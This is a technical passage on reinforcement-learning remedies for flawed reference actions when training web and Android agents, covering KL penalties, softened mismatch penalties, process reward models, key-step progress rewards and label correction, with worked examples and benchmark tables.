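F is the average probability that the agent copies a flawed reference. Suppose the agent used to scroll aimlessly on the home page and now clicks "Sale". M and F rise by the same amount, so the score improves but the guarantee doesn't change. If the agent used to search instead, U also falls, so the guarantee gets worse even though the score rises. The success rate may hardly change, because the agent can go back from the page of shoes, but the score has become misleading.

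### Penalising drift from the starting model

The first remedy in Yang and colleagues' recipe is the KL penalty, which discourages the agent from moving far from its starting model. Many recent training recipes leave it out. Yang and colleagues argue that agents need it because it limits both C and U. If the divergence from the starting model is at most ε on every screen, then

> C ≤ C₀ + H√(2ε)/ρ
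>
> U ≤ D + √(ε/2)

C₀ is the starting model's drift, ρ is the frequency of the rarest recorded screen, and D is the average probability that the starting model departs from the recorded action.

The second bound limits how often the agent takes valid actions that nobody recorded. It does this by keeping the agent close to the recordings, including the flawed ones. This makes the matching score a better predictor of success, but it doesn't make the agent better at the task.

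The inequality behind the penalty limits the change in any action's probability to √(ε/2), which is 10 percentage points when ε = 0.02. If the starting model clicks "Sale" 2% of the time, the trained agent can do so at most 12% of the time, so the penalty limits the flaw. But if fine-tuning on the same recordings has already raised the figure to 90%, the penalty preserves the flaw, because the agent must still click "Sale" at least 80% of the time. A developer who relies on the penalty therefore has a strong reason to clean the fine-tuning data first, as Yang and colleagues did.

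In practice the penalty lowers the reward by β times the divergence instead of setting a fixed ε. Yang and colleagues set β to 0.001 or 0.005, which mainly slows the agent's drift and is too weak to stop a flaw if training continues long enough. For example, an agent might start with a 2% chance of clicking "Sale", where that click earns 1.0 and everything else earns 0.1. By the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the agent ends up clicking "Sale" more than half the time unless β exceeds about 0.23.

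The penalty did help in their tests. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter model.

| β | AndroidControl, first attempt | AndroidControl, any of four attempts | AndroidWorld (live tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.8% | 58.0% | 21.7% |
| 0.001 | 55.8% | 65.8% | 25.2% |
| 0.01 | 51.5% | 64.8% | 21.7% |
| 0.05 | 49.8% | 66.1% | 20.0% |

With the best penalty setting, the agent completed about four more AndroidWorld tasks than it did when trained without a penalty. The penalty had a clearer effect on how well step accuracy predicted live success. The correlation between the two was 0.89 across checkpoints from runs with the penalty and 0.63 across checkpoints from runs without it. Without the penalty, the agent's choices became less varied and its test results declined even as its training reward rose.

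These experiments support using the penalty with filtered data. Yang and colleagues didn't vary the number of flawed references, so we can't tell from these results whether the penalty helps more or less when many references are flawed.

### Softening the penalty for mismatches

Their second remedy starts from the observation that a mismatch is weak evidence of a mistake. They leave positive advantages alone and multiply negative ones by

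> λ = min(λ₀ + κp, 1)

where p is the share of samples that match the recording, and λ₀ and κ are settings. With a positive κ, their usual choice, the agent gets a milder penalty for mismatches when few samples match. The reasoning is that an agent which rarely chooses the recorded action may well be choosing other valid ones.

For the eight samples with "Sale" as the reference, p is 0.25. If λ₀ and κ are both 0.5, λ is 0.625, so the six mismatches have an advantage of −0.36 instead of −0.58. The clicks on "Sale" keep their advantage of +1.73.

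Softer penalties help the search less than one might expect, because probabilities must add up to 1 and raising the probability of "Sale" leaves less for the other actions. The table shows the push on each action's raw score, assuming the samples reflect the agent's true probabilities.

| Action | Standard training | With λ = 0.625 | With no negative updates at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click "Sale" | +0.43 | +0.39 | +0.32 |
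| Search | −0.29 | −0.26 | −0.22 |
| Open the menu | −0.14 | −0.13 | −0.11 |

In this simplified setting, the remedy multiplies every part of the update by 1 − p(1 − λ). This shrinks the update without changing its direction, and the effect is smallest when matches are rare. In a real model, samples rarely reflect the probabilities exactly and one update affects many screens, so the remedy can do more than this calculation suggests.

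The rule helps even less as more samples copy the flawed step. Once seven of eight samples click "Sale", λ rises to 0.94, and the one sample that still searches gets nearly the full penalty. The formula penalizes mismatches more when the match rate is high, on the assumption that they are probably wrong. That assumption is sensible only if the reference is right.

With a 4-billion-parameter model, the scaling raised success from 39.1% to 42.6% on AndroidWorld, again about four tasks, and from 22.2% to 24.4% on WebArena-Lite-v2, a test on locally hosted websites. On AndroidControl, first-attempt accuracy rose by 2.5 points when the agent received only the overall task and fell by 1.3 points when it also received step-by-step instructions. Yang and colleagues say the scaling is sensitive to its settings and leave it out of their unrelated experiments. The gains are plausible for a method meant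 to protect valid alternatives.

### Judging the action instead of matching it

A reward that doesn't use the recorded action can't credit the agent for copying it. *PRO-CUA* (He et al.) uses a process reward model in this way. The agent first attempts 256 tasks on live websites in each of ten rounds, and the software stores every screen the agent reaches. For each stored screen, the agent then proposes several new actions without executing them. The process reward model receives the task, the earlier actions, the proposed action and a screenshot with the target marked. It scores the action 1 or 0 based on whether it fits the screen, avoids repetition and advances the task.

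On the shop's home page, a good judge would credit the search and the menu and reject "Sale", giving J = 1. It can also grade actions on screens that no annotator reached, including screens that follow the agent's mistakes, where a matching reward has nothing to compare the actions with.

He and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on the same screens, all from successful runs. The table shows the agent's success on WebVoyager.

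| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.5% |
| Matching reward | 34.7% |
| Process reward model, Qwen3-VL-4B | 36.6% |
| Process reward model, GPT-5-mini | 36.8% |

Matching accounts for most of the improvement, and judging adds about two points. Chance could produce a gap that small unless the test had thousands of tasks, though both judges scored higher.

More importantly, the comparison used no human recordings. The reference actions came from runs in which the agent itself had completed the task, and He and colleagues don't report how many of these actions were detours. The comparison therefore can't show how well a judge handles human flaws. It also can't separate the benefit of crediting valid alternatives from the benefit of refusing credit to poor references.

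GPT-5-mini was a much stricter judge than Qwen3-VL-4B, with an average reward of about 0.5 compared with more than 0.7, yet the agents trained on their rewards were almost equally good. Group-relative training compares actions only within a group, so a judge can be lenient as long as it still ranks good actions above bad ones. But this training can't correct for a judge that favors "Sale" as the annotator did. The reward judge isn't shown the page of shoes, so it is also less likely to detect the mistake than the judge *OpenCUA* uses to check recordings.

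Even with a perfect judge, an agent may keep a wasteful habit. If searching and opening the menu earn equal credit, Rad and colleagues' analysis predicts that the agent will settle on whichever it was more likely to choose at the start. An agent that has learned the long menu route from annotators would keep using it.

### Judges trained on the same recordings

He and colleagues prompted existing models to act as judges. But a developer who trains a judge on demonstrations can reintroduce the flawed references. For example, Hu, Xiong and colleagues trained their model on human steps, almost all of which were labeled 1.

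Another common method uses pairs. The recorded action is "preferred", an action proposed by some model is "rejected", and training minimises

> −log σ(score of preferred action − score of rejected action)

where σ is now the function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Web-Shepherd, a process reward model for web agents released in 2025, learns from pairs of this kind. When the recording contains the click on "Sale" and a model proposed the search, the pair teaches the judge to score "Sale" above searching.

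Filtering usually discards pairs whose rejected action might be valid. If the rejected action was the search and the filter recognises it as valid, the pair is removed and the search no longer counts as rejected. But if the rejected action was scrolling, the pair stays in the data and "Sale" still counts as preferred. To catch that, someone has to check the preferred action too.

One advantage of a trained judge over direct matching is that it averages over many recordings. Suppose "Sale" is preferred in 11% of the training pairs that compare it with searching. The best-fitting score for "Sale" minus the score for searching is then log(0.11/0.89), or −2.1, so the judge scores searching higher even on the screen where the annotator clicked "Sale". If most annotators open "Sale" first and it is preferred in 70% of the pairs, the difference is +0.85 and the judge scores "Sale" higher. It will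 then reward the annotators' habit on home pages that appear in no recording, which a matching reward can't do.

### Crediting only the steps that successful runs share

ProgRM trains its reward model to estimate progress from key steps that successful trajectories share, instead of treating every recorded step as good. To find the key steps, it looks for the longest common subsequence of the trajectories, which is the longest list of steps that occur in the same order in each, with or without other steps in between. The table compares the jacket recording with three possible second recordings of the same task.

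| Second recording | Key steps the two share | What happens to the click on "Sale" |
|---|---|---|
| Search, tick "Under $50", open the jacket | Search, tick, open | Drops out |
| Menu, "Clothing", "Men", "Jackets", "Black", tick "Under $50", open the jacket | Tick, open | Drops out, along with the search |
| "Sale", go back, search, tick "Under $50", open the jacket | All five | Becomes a key step |

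The method therefore leaves out a detour unless both people took it. If a quarter of shoppers open "Sale" first, two independent recordings will both include that click about 6% of the time, and three will all include it less than 2% of the time. If half of shoppers open it first, the figures are 25% and about 13%.

Adding recordings removes detours from the key steps, but it also removes every step that belongs to only one working route. In the second row, neither the search nor the menu counts as progress, so the agent gets no guidance on the home page. The step back from the page of shoes is not a key step in either of the first two rows, so progress labels don't reward recovering from a mistake.

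The method also needs several successful trajectories of the same task, but Mind2Web and similar datasets have only one for each task. A developer could add agent runs, which cost less than new human recordings, although agents trained on the same demonstrations may take the same detours.

### Correcting the reference during training

Some methods keep the flawed labels and correct for their errors during training. If developers know how often, on average, the labels wrongly give or deny credit, they can rescale the rewards to cancel the expected error. Gupta and Joshi report that one such correction raised a model's score from 20.4 to 31.2 in a test where the rewards wrongly rejected answers in certain formats.

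The correction failed on wrong answers tied to particular questions, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. An average rate doesn't identify which references are wrong. Zhu and Kang tried five modified training algorithms, including one of these corrections, on data with 50% wrong answers. None did noticeably better than ordinary group-relative training, and all ended more than 3% below training on clean data.

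Yang, Zhu and colleagues replace suspect labels during training. For the first few passes over the data, their method only records the model's most frequent answer to each problem and how frequent it is. After that, it replaces the label with this answer if the answer has become steadily more common and has been the most frequent one for most of training. With half the labels wrong in a way the model could reproduce, the average mathematics score rose from 35.5 to 41.9, and more than 90% of the answers the method selected were right. With 90% of the labels wrong, the score rose only from 21.7 to 25.1, about the same as the untrained model's score.

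Unlike the penalties, this method passes the test, because it changes which action earns credit. If the agent gradually learns to search from other recordings, searching becomes its usual first action on this home page too. The method then replaces "Sale" with the search, and J turns positive. But if the agent's usual first action is already "Sale", the method keeps it as the label. The method could also replace an efficient shortcut that the agent seldom uses with a more ordinary action, as an agreement filter can. Nobody seems to have tried the method on recorded steps, where several answers can be right at once.

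A few trustworthy labels can help where the agent's own choices don't. Gupta and Joshi report that in the arithmetic experiments with faulty checkers, using an error-free checker at every tenth training step meant that learning was delayed instead of reaching a permanent plateau. Preventing a collapse required an error-free check at every second step, and even then the model kept using the trigger word. In a separate study, where a model's own majority vote served as the label, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not if they picked them at random. For recorded demonstrations, the obvious steps to review are those where the agent's usual action keeps differing from the reference. Reviewing only those steps would miss the habits that agents and annotators share, and finding those would require a reviewer who knows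 a better way to do the task.
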